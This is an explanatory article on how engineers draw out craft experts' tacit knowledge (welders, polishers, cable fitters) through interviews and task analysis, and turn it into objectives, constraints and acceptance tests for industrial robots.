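# Eliciting Craft Experts' Tacit Knowledge to Specify Objectives for Industrial Robots

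## What skilled workers know and what a robot must be told

Eliciting tacit knowledge means drawing out the judgments that skilled workers use but cannot readily put into words. Manufacturers need those judgments when they want a robot to take over part of a craft job such as welding, polishing, soldering or fitting cables. For example, a welder sees from the molten pool that the torch is moving too fast, and a polisher feels the abrasive go dull. The robot can use these judgments only after someone writes them into a program or supplies data from which the robot can learn them. The expert, whose judgment the robot needs, and the engineer, who builds the robot system, do most of this work.

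### Tacit knowledge and its kinds

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", as he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (2009, first published in 1966). He had explained this in an earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the ride (focal awareness) while relying on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). Polanyi argued that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball fails to make the stroke.

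The same account applies to tools. Someone exploring a cavity with a probe feels the contact at the tip of the probe and hardly notices the pressure on the fingers. A polisher likewise attends to the surface under the pad. "How hard do you press?" is an awkward question for the polisher, who relies on that pressure without paying attention to it.

Some of this knowledge is recoverable. Polanyi described experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shocks, but when asked which syllables preceded them, they named the wrong ones. Anyone who knew the right syllables could easily notice them. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, so questioning them could not have revealed it. Polanyi allowed that motion studies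 can find some of the movements in a skill, but a learner must still discover how to coordinate them. Teaching succeeds because pupils use their own intelligence to fill in what the instructions leave out, which a conventional robot program does not do.

Polanyi held that an apprentice who watches a master unconsciously picks up rules of the art, including some that nobody knows explicitly. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* raises the objection that people can describe, draw or mime a gesture. They can do this for the grip on a hammer, but it is less clear that they can do it for the moment when a craftsman decides to stop.

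When instructing a robot, it helps to separate three things that an expert knows. The first is bodily skill, the control of movement and force. The second is perceptual judgment, the recognition of a state by its look, sound or feel. Polanyi compared this judgment to recognising a face. The British police of his day had a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Bodily skill and perceptual judgment often work together. A doctor who taps a patient's chest uses a delicate movement to produce sounds and vibrations, then interprets them.

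The expert also knows what customers and colleagues expect, such as how much haze a buyer will accept on the underside of a tap, or which small defects the paint shop will cover anyway. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this kind of knowledge, which belongs more to a group than to any one person's body, collective tacit knowledge. He calls bodily know-how somatic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins adds a relational kind, which stays untold for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or not realising that the listener needs to know. An engineer can get relational knowledge by asking the right question, although experts leave a good deal out when they explain their work. Collins argues that science could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, while collective knowledge resists this "as far as we can foresee". He also stresses that the kinds usually occur together. A single polishing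 stroke can involve a practised wrist movement, skill in reading the reflection and a sense of what the customer expects.

### How factories program robots

Most factory robots are programmed with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box. An operator moves the arm in small steps, stores each important position as a waypoint, and sets the order of the waypoints, as *KUKAloha* (2026) describes. The robot then replays the sequence. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (Outeiro, Holt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has been the standard method for decades. Engineers can also compute a path offline from a computer model of the part, so the robot can keep working in the meantime.

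Replay works well when each part arrives in the same place and condition. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in its history of the field, describes early robots as executing fixed tasks from hard-coded instructions. Cameras and force sensors later let robots pick up parts that lay slightly out of position, but the task stayed fixed.

Fitting a car's wire harness, a bundle of cables with connectors, remains largely manual work. The cables flex, and there are many product variants. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the harness and socket can each be several millimetres out of position, while the connectors tolerate errors of less than one millimetre. The usual remedy is to have the robot search by touching the surface at one point after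 another until the plug drops in. The researchers tried this with five connector types and the centre console of an Audi, which they shifted at random by up to 2 mm before each attempt. They also varied the search settings at random to gather training data. In about 200 test runs per connector type, the robot failed to find the socket 28 to 96 times, depending on the type. Because the settings were deliberately untuned, these figures show how difficult the job is, not the best a robot can do.

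Flat ribbon cables are harder still in one respect, because their wires are joined side by side and the terminals cannot move independently as the robot pushes them into a plastic housing with very little clearance. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that this step is also still done largely by hand.

Other jobs remain manual because of cost. In *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics*, Kavousian, Tesic and colleagues (2026) point out that for small batches, the cost of setting up the robot can determine whether automation pays, and that many companies cannot find enough robot programmers. Every new variant may need a new program. Researchers are now using language models to make programming easier. Kavousian and colleagues use one to turn speech and gestures into robot programs, and *Retrieval-grounded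 robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) combines one with manuals, validated examples and simulation.

Writing robot programs faster does not determine what they should achieve. Zhang and colleagues find that general-purpose models know too little about industrial processes and tend to overlook geometric, mechanical, safety or quality constraints in their plans. In finishing work, what is missing is often knowledge of when to stop. Outeiro and colleagues note that for one-off 3D-printed metal parts, this decision depends on watching the surface during the process. In their system, the robot holds the part in a bowl of moving abrasive, an optical instrument measures the surface at intervals, and a remote operator uses the resulting height map to decide whether to continue, turn the part or stop.

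### The parts of a specification

The engineer must get four kinds of information from the expert, which together make up the specification. The objective is what the robot works towards, either a score to maximise or minimise or a target to reach. A constraint is a limit that the robot must keep whatever its score, such as a maximum contact force. The completion test is the rule the robot uses to determine when a step is over, and the acceptance test is the check on whether the finished part is good enough.

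An objective can be very short. Kienle and colleagues wrote theirs for connector fitting as

Φ = w_s Φ_s + w_c Φ_c,

where Φ_s concerns success, Φ_c concerns cycle time, and the two weights w_s and w_c set their relative importance. The optimiser adjusts the search to make Φ as small as possible. The weights carry a judgment about the business: they fix how much extra time the robot should spend to avoid a failed connection. Somebody who knows what a loose plug costs further down the line ought to choose them.

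*CHEQ-ing the Box* (Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, 2025) gives a fuller example, a polishing robot. The arm pushed a non-rotating tool over a curved, 3D-printed bridge, along a path through seven points. The robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The objective was the reward, a weighted sum of terms for staying on the path, moving along it in the right direction, and keeping speed and force near their targets of 0.05 metres per second and 5 newtons. The constraints were limits on force, speed, position and tool angle, and a trial ended as soon as the robot broke one. The task was complete when the tool had wiped all seven points.

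None of the reward terms measures the surface. A robot could collect nearly all the reward, stay within every limit, wipe every point and still leave a scratch from a piece of grit under the tool. Any polisher would reject that part. This is a specification gap, meaning something the expert would require or forbid that the specification leaves out or states wrongly.

Completion tests often have gaps because the easiest thing to count is seldom the thing that matters. In abrasive finishing, Outeiro and colleagues warn against using the number of times the abrasive strikes each area of a part as a stand-in for material removed, citing work on surfaces that the abrasive reaches poorly. A better test exists for sanding off a coating. *RoboFin3D* (2026), a simulator for robotic finishing, tracks the fraction of the coating's thickness that the pad has removed at each point, and the coating is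 gone where the fraction reaches 1.

### A gap in a polishing objective

A gap can also hide inside a formula that is physically correct. Preston's law, a standard rule for grinding and polishing, makes the rate of material removal at each point proportional to pressure times rubbing speed. *From Rock Tumbling to Telescope Mirror Grinding* (2026) uses it to model how an astronomer's mirror gets its shape, and puts the content plainly: pressing harder and rubbing faster both remove material sooner, and with no pressure or no motion nothing comes off. If the contact area stays constant, force can stand in for pressure. Cramer and colleagues accordingly write

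dh/dt = c · F · v,

where h is the thickness of the material, F the normal force (the push at right angles to the surface), v the speed of the tool along its path, and c a constant.

Suppose an engineer sets the robot's objective as keeping this rate, F · v, at 1,000. A force of 10 N at 100 mm/s and a force of 20 N at 50 mm/s meet that objective equally well.

They do different things to the part. If the contact patch has length L in the direction of travel, each point on the surface spends a time L/v under the tool. The depth removed in one pass is the rate multiplied by that time:

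depth = c · F · v × L/v = c · F · L.

The speed cancels out, so depth per pass depends on force alone, and the slow, heavy setting cuts twice as deep. It also takes 20 seconds on a one-metre path instead of 10. Two light passes would remove the same amount in 20 seconds and allow the surface to be inspected after the first. If a light pass removes 60 per cent of a protective coating, one heavy pass cuts through it. The doubled force may also bend a thin panel or round off an edge, and the removal rate does not measure either effect.

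Cramer and colleagues ruled out heavy passes by giving force and speed separate targets. This is stricter than their formula, which requires only that the product of force and speed stay constant to keep the removal rate steady. A maximum force or a maximum depth per pass would also work, but someone who knows how thin the coating is and what the part can bear still has to choose the right value.

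With a spinning tool, "speed" can mean two things. *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy for Multi-Stage Robotic Polishing* (2026) explains that the spindle largely sets the rubbing speed, while the feed speed, at which the tool travels over the part, mainly affects how long it dwells on each spot. At a fixed spindle speed, doubling the force and halving the feed removes four times the depth of material in a pass. The paper's method estimates from earlier trials how force, rubbing speed and feed affect roughness, then restricts force and feed to combinations that should meet the roughness requirement. The constraints therefore include the part of the acceptance test that a roughness figure can measure, but not the rest.

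### The bread machine dispute

The best-known argument over how much of an expert's knowledge can end up in a machine concerns a bread maker. In the mid-1980s Matsushita Electric, now Panasonic, was developing one for the home, and its early prototypes made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Back at the company she described the movement as a "twisting stretch", and after about a year of trials the engineers had a machine that imitated it, with ribs inside the pan to hold the dough. The Japan Times (2020) dates the launch to 1986, while Panasonic dates it to 1987.

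The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka made the story famous as a case of knowledge conversion. In his account, Tanaka first acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working beside him, then made it increasingly explicit by putting it into words that her colleagues could use to build the machine. Panasonic's marketing stays close to this version, still advertising a kneading blade and ribs that mimic a master baker's techniques.

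To test the claim that a bread machine contains a baker's tacit knowledge, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins made bread with and without one and compared the actions involved (*The bread-making machine*, 2007). They concluded that the machine reproduces the mechanical counterpart of only a few of the things a baker does, and that people supply the rest. The manual's writer provides instructions a beginner can follow, and the user weighs the flour, picks a programme and decides whether the loaf is fit to eat. A master baker needs no such help. Ribeiro and Collins therefore reject the claim and call the machine a "social prosthesis", a device that works because people have rearranged the world around it. Collins has since added that machines can do a great deal of a master baker's work but cannot make the collective judgment of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

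In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay doubts even that the twist mattered much. He argues that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and how it is baked, and that the team changed many things during the long development, so one of the other changes may have fixed the problem. If the trouble lay in the kneading, copying the baker may well have helped. Either way, in his view, the designers replaced the baker's problem with one a machine could solve rather than transferring a skill, much as engineers achieved flight without imitating birds.

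In reply, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, conceded, or at least clarified, that embodied knowledge at the tacit end of the scale cannot be represented in language, drawings or manuals, and that software can never capture an expert's knowledge in full. They maintained that such knowledge can still become a basis for more explicit knowledge, and so for automated processes.

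On Nonaka's reading, an engineer building a robot should practise the job at the workbench, look for movements and cues that nobody has yet named, and turn each into a requirement. The risk is that the engineer stops there, assuming that a robot which performs the twist has the skill. Ribeiro and Collins focus on the people around the machine. A polishing cell may work only because the person who loads it quietly sets aside bent parts, and it will start producing scrap when the factory moves that person elsewhere. On their view, the engineer should write down what each of these people contributes and leave the acceptance test with someone who knows what customers will tolerate. A camera system trained on an inspector's past verdicts could copy many of them, but somebody would still have to notice when the customer's standard changed.

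The evidence from the bread maker is thin. It is a single product, the account of its success came from those who succeeded, and the team changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the twist. Ribeiro and Collins compared the two ways of making bread, although the comparison rests on their own classification of the actions. Their reading is still the safer one to work from, because an engineer who wrongly follows it makes the factory pay for some unnecessary inspection, while one who wrongly assumes that the skill is in the machine lets bad parts reach the customer.

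## Choosing experts and interviewing them about their decisions

Engineers who want to capture a craft worker's judgment must first decide whom to interview. Many researchers count anyone with ten years in a job as an expert. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces this rule to studies of famous musicians and chess players. He considers it unreliable because ten years was only an average and people need different amounts of practice. Some workers become journeymen, who do competent work without supervision, and never advance further. Hoffman defines an expert as a journeyman whose judgments are unusually accurate, whom colleagues regard highly, and who can handle certain rare or difficult cases.

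Hoffman recommends combining at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career history, licences and professional achievements, measured performance, colleagues' accounts of whom they turn to for help, and the knowledge people show in detailed interviews. In a polishing shop, the engineer could compare rework records and then ask each polisher whom they would go to for help with a difficult part. Rework records alone can mislead, since a supervisor may give the hardest parts to the best polisher. Hoffman also warns against assuming that people are expert at what seems to be their main task, since a polisher who is excellent at taps may be average at flat panels.

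Hoffman describes a project at electric utilities in the United States, which feared losing the knowledge of retiring staff. There was no time to measure performance, so managers chose the experts. They looked for people who knew something important that few or no others knew, and for people who could do rare jobs, such as repairing a unit that fails about once in ten years. They left out anyone whose knowledge concerned equipment that the company was about to replace. A robot project can apply the same filter, because a polisher's way of coping with an old machine's vibration is of no use if the machine is being replaced. Hoffman accepts that a manager's choice does not prove expertise. He also notes that there are few documented cases in which his approach failed, so it is hard to tell how much the extra checking helps.

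### Why experts may hold back

Gavrilova and Andreeva (2012), in *Knowledge elicitation techniques in a knowledge management context*, argue that people share what they know only if they have the motivation, the opportunity and the ability at the same time. Some employees hoard knowledge, some firms give them no time or occasion to pass it on, and some people explain themselves badly. The paper therefore finds Nonaka's theory of knowledge conversion somewhat idealistic, because it assumes that people are willing and able to put their knowledge into words. Gavrilova and Andreeva propose using an analyst with the skill and the mandate to draw knowledge out of others. In a robot project, the engineer often has to take this role.

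An analyst can make up for an expert's lack of ability by asking better questions, and a manager can create the opportunity by paying for hours away from the line. Motivation is harder because a welder may reasonably suspect that a full answer will lead to someone losing a job, and no interviewing technique removes that suspicion. The employer has to say what will happen to the welders, preferably before the first interview. Gavrilova and Andreeva base their argument on a literature review and one author's twenty years of practice, so it remains untested whether an analyst gets more out of an unwilling expert.

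Reluctance can have other causes. Wood, Rust and Horne (2009), in *A Tacit Understanding*, studied traditional knife makers in Sheffield and found that skilled practitioners tend to give brief, oversimplified answers that sometimes differ from what they do. One craftsman in Wood's earlier work had a theory of his own technique that did not match his practice. He agreed to reconsider it only after Wood persuaded him to watch a video of himself, and she thought it unwise to challenge most other people like this. A maker of folding knives was unwilling to let a learner question him at all.

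Perceived differences in status can also affect an interview. In *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight*, Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018) trained 25 engineering professionals at a petroleum additives company to interview one another about their expertise. In one group, the interviewee felt confident of having given "robust" information, but the answers were curt and at times condescending, which the participants attributed to a perceived difference in seniority. A young automation engineer interviewing a master polisher could easily have the same problem. All the participants found the interviews tiring and needed regular breaks. It helped when the interviewer varied the questions and periodically summarized the answers so that both sides could check them.

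### Breaking the job into steps

Before asking about decisions, the engineer needs an outline of the job, which hierarchical task analysis provides. The analyst divides the overall goal into sub-goals and divides those again, down to single operations such as picking up a tool. At each level, a plan states the order of the parts and which of them happen together. The dividing could continue indefinitely, so analysts usually stop when every operation is clear to both them and the expert.

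In *Automating Human Skills*, Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker (2013) tried this on tungsten inert gas (TIG) welding at Cranfield University. In this process, an electric arc from a tungsten electrode melts the metal while a gas shields it from the air. The welder moves the torch with one hand, feeds in a filler rod with the other and works a pedal with one foot. The researchers chose a weld that takes five to ten minutes and is simple enough to analyse but still requires many judgments.

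Two welders with at least ten years' experience took part, each at their own workplace. After informal talks to plan the work and build rapport, the researchers held two sessions with each welder, each lasting 2.5 to 4.5 hours. In the first, the welder set up and laid several welds, explained them and answered questions. In the second, the welder taught a novice to do the same while the researchers took notes. The researchers kept observing until nothing new emerged. One of the welders then reviewed the analysis, and an independent expert reviewed it after that. The task takes ten minutes at most, and the main sessions took 10 to 18 hours in total.

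The resulting hierarchy starts with setting up the equipment, doing a dry run and tacking the pieces together, followed by the weld and then inspection. In the plan for the weld, the welder first positions the torch and completes two other steps. The welder then manipulates the rod, controls the torch and carries out a third activity, all at the same time, until the weld is finished. The engineer can infer from this that the robot needs to coordinate these movements continuously instead of completing one before starting the next.

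The published hierarchy also contains a small error, because its top-level plan runs from step 1 to step 4 and omits inspection, which is step 5. Any welder would inspect the weld anyway, but a robot that followed the plan exactly would stop after laying the weld, without inspecting it.

Engineers often skip task analysis. Micheler, Goh and Lohse (2020), in *A transformation of human operation approach to inform system design for automation*, reviewed the diagrams and models that engineers use to represent production processes, and found that many do not require one. They infer that engineers usually build these models from their own understanding of the process. If so, the automation will omit any decision or variation that the engineer has not noticed. However, the detail of a task analysis depends on the analyst, and two analysts may produce different results. Micheler and colleagues reduce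 one source of inconsistency by using software to group the recorded operations into functions for the robot to perform, though the software cannot recover decisions that nobody recorded.

Even a careful task hierarchy covers only the job the analyst studied. In *Exploring Operator Requirements for Human-Robot Collaboration in a Composite Lay-Up Process*, Zhang, Bathaei Javareshk and Fletcher (2025) analysed how workers at an aerospace supplier lay sheets of resin-coated fabric to make parts for aircraft interiors. They used the official instructions and observation to divide the job into 16 steps, each with two to six smaller tasks. The operators checked the result and, in discussion, added that pressing large sheets into the corners of a curved surface can be difficult and slow even for two people. The hierarchy did not include this because the job under study used a flat surface. An engineer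 who had designed a robot from the hierarchy alone would have missed this harder work.

### From a faint hiss to a robot requirement

A list of operations tells the engineer what the welder does but gives few of the reasons. To find these, Caird-Daley and colleagues added a second method, task decomposition, which takes a single operation or sub-goal and describes it under fixed headings. Theirs included its purpose, the cue that the welder notices, the decision, the action, any critical value and the likely errors. Their entry for controlling the torch has three rows:

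| Purpose | Cue | Decision | Action | Critical value | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the heat evenly | Sight: the plane of the weld pool | Is the pool in the wrong plane? | Move the torch horizontally to even out the heat over the seam | None given | Reduced penetration |
| Control the torch speed | Touch: how tacky the pool feels when the rod dips into it | Is the pool too viscous? | Change the torch speed, or adjust the current with the pedal | None given | Too slow: heat builds up and makes a hole. Too fast: reduced penetration |
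| Keep the electrode at the best height | Sound: a faint hiss | Is the electrode too high? | Move the electrode back to the correct height | 2 mm above the parent metal | Too high: less heat |

The parent metal is the metal of the pieces that the weld joins. Other headings for the third row add that the welder must keep the tip of the filler rod inside the envelope of shielding gas, and that the details vary with the type and thickness of metal. An engineer could turn all this into a requirement:

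> While the arc burns, hold the electrode tip 2 ± *t* mm above the parent metal. If the gap grows beyond 2 + *t* mm, lower the torch within *s* seconds. Keep the filler rod's tip inside the shielding gas throughout. These values apply to metal *M* of thickness *d*.

In the specification, the height is a target and so part of the objective, while the sentence about the filler rod is a constraint. The letters mark what the engineer still has to find out. A welder corrects the height without thinking in tenths of a millimetre and may not know what *t* should be, but the engineer can lay test welds at several heights and ask the welder which would pass.

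The requirement leaves out the hiss. A welder judges the gap by ear because nobody can measure it with a ruler, but a robot can estimate it in other ways, such as from the arc voltage, which rises as the arc gets longer. Replacing the cue with a measurement is often sensible, but the welder may also use the hiss to notice something else, such as a fault in the gas supply, and the robot would then miss a warning that nobody thought to mention. It is therefore useful to ask "What else makes it hiss?" It is also useful to ask "How do you know when you are too low?", because the row has a cue for only one direction, and a tungsten tip that touches the pool contaminates the weld.

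Holding the right height does not guarantee a good weld either. The likely error in two of the three rows is reduced penetration, which suggests that the acceptance test should check the weld's penetration depth regardless of the height record.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

The table has an exact figure for height but none for the plane of the pool. Caird-Daley and colleagues explained such differences with a scheme, published by the Danish systems researcher Jens Rasmussen in 1983, that sorts human performance into three levels. At the skill-based level, a person carries out routine, well-learned actions with little conscious effort, as when a welder keeps the torch steady. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a problem and applies a known response, such as changing the speed or current when the pool is too thick. At the knowledge-based level, the person has no obvious response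 and must reason one out, for example when an unfamiliar alloy keeps cracking. The names can be confusing, because tacit knowledge belongs mainly to the skill-based level, and knowledge-based reasoning is the easiest to put into words.

The two welders worked mostly between the skill-based and rule-based levels. Noticing and judging a cue tended to be skill-based, because it depended on their subjective reading of what they saw, heard or felt. Choosing a response, or working to a known value such as 2 mm, was more often rule-based. One row of the table can therefore contain both. The instruction "Move the electrode to 2 mm" is easy to write down, but recognising the faint hiss in a noisy workshop takes practice.

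The researchers found the skill-based parts the hardest to represent fully. An experienced welder understands "looking for the weld pool to be in the correct plane", but the phrase doesn't give an engineer an angle, a tolerance or any way to tell a correct pool from a wrong one. Such rows are better used to identify data the engineer must collect, in this case pictures of good and bad pools with the welder's verdict on each.

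Caird-Daley and colleagues suggest that rule-based parts may be better candidates for automation, partly because they tended to include a way to recover from errors, while the skill-based parts showed little potential for recovery. However, in the row about the pool's plane, the entry for correcting errors is "n/a", although the action in the same row, moving the torch, looks like a correction. An "n/a" may therefore mean either that no remedy exists or only that nobody put it into words.

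The researchers found no knowledge-based operations in the welding, which they expected because the welders were experienced and the job was simple. An engineer therefore can't learn from the study how the welders would handle an unfamiliar problem, which a robot will eventually encounter.

### Interviews about difficult decisions

Psychologists have developed interviews for these situations as part of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that use structured interviews and observation to bring out the decisions and cues behind skilled work. The best established is the critical decision method, which Militello (2026) describes in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*. The interviewer asks the expert to recall a challenging incident and spends up to two hours on it, first establishing a timeline and then going back over it to ask what the expert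 noticed, what it seemed to mean, and what the expert did about it. A polisher might describe the day a batch of taps came out cloudy, starting with the first sign of trouble. Experts find it easier to recall a real incident than to state general principles.

There is some evidence that these accounts are stable and useful. Militello cites one study in which people retold incidents the same way three and five months later, although a consistent memory can still be wrong. In research on nurses, an independent group judged the findings accurate, and the findings included aspects of expertise missing from the existing training materials.

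The method is hard to use well, and new interviewers struggle to find a suitable incident and establish the timeline before they start probing. The US Navy wanted a method its instructors and course designers could use without training in psychology, and Militello led a team that spent two and a half years developing one. She and Robert Hutton published the result in 1998 as *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*. It consists of three interviews.

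The task diagram is the shortest interview, generally taking 20 minutes or less. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which ones require difficult thinking, while the interviewer draws the steps on a whiteboard and circles the hard ones. For polishing a tap, the steps might be inspecting the casting, choosing an abrasive, removing the scratches, buffing and checking the finish. If the polisher says the first and last are hard, the engineer knows to spend the remaining time on those.

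In the knowledge audit, the interviewer works through a list of questions about things experts are known to do well, and asks for a real example of each. Gore and colleagues give the wording of the questions. One asks whether part of a situation has ever "popped" out at the expert when others missed it. Others cover tricks of the trade, improvisation, spotting anomalies and monitoring one's own performance. A question about equipment is especially useful for robot design because it asks about times when the expert's judgment disagreed with the instruments. A polisher might answer that the gauge passes parts with a faint ripple that shows up only under shop lighting, which would reveal a gap in the acceptance test to the engineer. For each example, the interviewer asks what cues and strategy the expert used and why a novice would find it hard. The audit can take up to two hours.

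In a simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging prepared scenario instead of recalling a past incident. The scenario can be on paper or in a realistic simulator. The expert then picks out the main events and decisions, and the interviewer asks how the expert assessed the situation at each one, which cues mattered, and what mistakes a less experienced person would make. In a workshop, a real part can serve as the simulator. For example, the engineer might hand the polisher a tap with a deep scratch close to a thin edge and ask what to do next.

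Militello stresses that the three interviews need not follow a fixed order and that a project can use any of them alone. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, advise using such methods only where the work is complex and the thinking behind it is hard to put into words. If the engineer mainly wants to know the features of the task, a simpler method will do. A two-hour interview about loading a fixture, for example, is probably unnecessary.

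To test the three methods, Militello recruited graduate students in psychology with no experience of cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval technicians who operated electronic warfare equipment. Judges who did not know how each student had conducted the interviews rated the information about the experts' thinking as relevant and accurate. This suggests that an engineer could learn the methods in a day. However, Militello helped invent the methods, and the judges rated only what the students had found, so we don't know how much they missed. The result also may not apply to crafts that depend on how a surface feels to the hand, since neither firefighting nor electronic warfare does.

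Gavrilova and Andreeva are less hopeful about interviews of any kind. They rate eight elicitation techniques and say that interviews "may work" for tacit knowledge but suit explicit knowledge much better. For tacit knowledge, they rate observation higher and give their top mark to role games, in which experts act out their work in a prepared scenario. They present the ratings as their own opinion, but the order makes sense for craft work, since a simulation interview in which the polisher handles a real part is much like a role game.

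Teaching has a similar advantage. The welders at Cranfield had to become more aware of what they did to explain it to the novices. Wood and colleagues saw this happen when Grace Horne, a knife maker, took lessons from a blade grinder who had started his apprenticeship in 1957. She asked how he knew that the blade was at the correct angle to the stone. He replied, "You just feel it," and a second attempt got no further. Then he watched her grind a blade, saw that she was holding it too steeply, and mimed a small rocking movement of the hand. She later described the movement as feeling for the front edge, then the back edge, and settling on an angle between the two.

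The grinder could not describe the feeling, but he could show her a movement for finding it. He revealed this movement only when he had a beginner's mistake to correct. An engineer could try it on a robot with a force sensor, tilting the blade until the contact shifts from one edge to the other and then setting the angle between those limits.

### How much experts leave out

Studies of surgeons provide the clearest measurements of what experts omit. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same three using cognitive task analysis. They recruited three more surgeons for further analysis of the procedure and drew up a reference list of 46 steps: 27 actions, 14 items of clinical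 knowledge and 5 decisions.

While teaching, the experts left out on average 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13 per cent of the actions. In the interviews, they first described 44 per cent of the procedure's 46 steps without help, and had covered 66 per cent after the interviewer prompted them.

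*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of questioning ten trauma surgeons about inserting a temporary shunt into the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The cognitive task analysis interview produced a more complete and accurate description than the other interviews. Having the instruments to hand also seemed to help, which is a good reason to interview a polisher at the bench.

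These studies are very small. The figure of 73 per cent comes from three people and five decisions, and it would have fallen to about 53 per cent had each of them mentioned one more decision. Clark and colleagues gave the structured interview to only one surgeon, who may have been better at explaining. Both studies also concern surgery, which has textbooks and formal teaching. Craft workers who have never had to explain their work might leave out more, but neither study tested this. The direction of the results is easier to believe than the exact percentages, because both teams found that experts omitted most of the decisions, which are the part a robot program needs.

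A third of the steps were still missing after prompting. The true share may be larger, because a step that none of the surgeons mentioned would probably not be on the reference list. The teaching results also qualify the good experience at Cranfield. Experts can leave out most of their decisions when they teach, so filming a lesson is not enough. At Cranfield, the researchers were present, asked questions over several sessions and had the result reviewed.

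A gap of this size matters more for robots than for people. Gore and colleagues mention a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) of training designed with cognitive task analysis. It found a large average benefit, 0.87 standard deviations, but included only a small number of studies. Those trainees could fill in whatever the experts had left out, as Polanyi's pupils did.

The figures also bear on how many experts to interview. If each one mentions 66 per cent of the steps after prompting, and if their omissions were independent, two experts together would cover

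1 − 0.34² ≈ 88 per cent,

and three would cover 1 − 0.34³ ≈ 96 per cent. Real experts will do worse than this, because long practice makes the same parts of a job automatic for all of them and they tend to forget the same things. The calculation still shows why a second and third interview are worth having, and why the tenth may add little. Small samples are normal in this field. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, had to adapt the methods before they could use them with 102 anaesthesiologists.

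An engineer can reasonably start with two or three experts and continue until a new interview yields nothing new, as the Cranfield researchers did with their sessions. At that point, more interviews of the same kind would be wasted, but steps that every expert performs without noticing will still be missing. To find them, the engineer needs recordings of the work or an outside reviewer.

### When experts disagree

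Interviewing more than one expert produces contradictions, many of them only in wording. Hoffman reports that when an experienced forecaster reviewed what other weather forecasters had said about their field, about 90 per cent of the statements held up, and most of the disagreements concerned wording. If two polishers call the same defect "haze" and "bloom", they can resolve the difference by pointing to it on a part.

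Experts sometimes reach the same result by different methods. Caird-Daley and colleagues noticed that their two welders differed where the job allowed a choice, such as how to correct a weld pool that is too viscous. A welder can move the torch more slowly or raise the current, and both put more heat into the metal. If an engineer programmed both as separate rules, the robot could apply them together and burn a hole. Picking one method is safer, as is specifying the condition the pool should be in and letting the robot choose the method. The researchers thought these preferences probably came from rules of thumb each welder had developed through experience, but with only two welders they could not say how much the differences mattered.

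Experts may also disagree about what counts as good enough. If one polisher rejects a slight haze that another accepts, describing the haze more carefully will not help, because they are applying different standards. Such standards are part of the collective knowledge that Collins describes, and the customer or whoever deals with complaints should decide which one applies. Until then, the engineer can set the robot to the stricter standard and record who held which view.

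Gavrilova and Andreeva suggest resolving disputes through a round table of three to seven experts with equal rights, but they note that it is costly and that peer pressure and existing relationships can distort what people say. Zhang and colleagues held a group session of about two hours with five composite workers, who had 2 to 30 years of experience. A group session is quick and lets people build on one another's remarks, but a worker with two years' experience may be reluctant to contradict one with thirty. Asking each person to judge a few parts privately beforehand would reveal differences that the discussion might hide.

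### Comparing the expert's expectations with the robot's design

The interviews described so far were designed to train people, who already know that parts are fragile and slow down near a colleague. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that robots have none of these expectations unless an engineer supplies them. For example, a person fetching an object from a room with a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told, whereas a robot needs "quietly" as an explicit constraint.

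Leahy and Siu's proposal, robot task analysis, adapts the three interviews of applied cognitive task analysis. In the task diagram interview, the interviewer also asks about the physical and sensory aspects of each step, which people usually take for granted. The knowledge audit establishes what information the task requires, ideally before the engineers settle on the sensors and algorithms they prefer. For the simulation interview, Leahy and Siu expect engineers will also need to spend considerable time shadowing the expert at work.

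The engineers then propose a robot and check it with an expectations matrix. The rows list what people expect, both in general and in the particular trade. The columns list parts of the design, such as sensors, controllers, motion planning and communication with users. For each pair, the team asks whether the expectation affects that part of the robot. For example, people generally expect smooth movements. The team might already have built this into the controller, but the matrix would show that it also concerns the motion planner, where a common type of algorithm produces jagged paths that people dislike.

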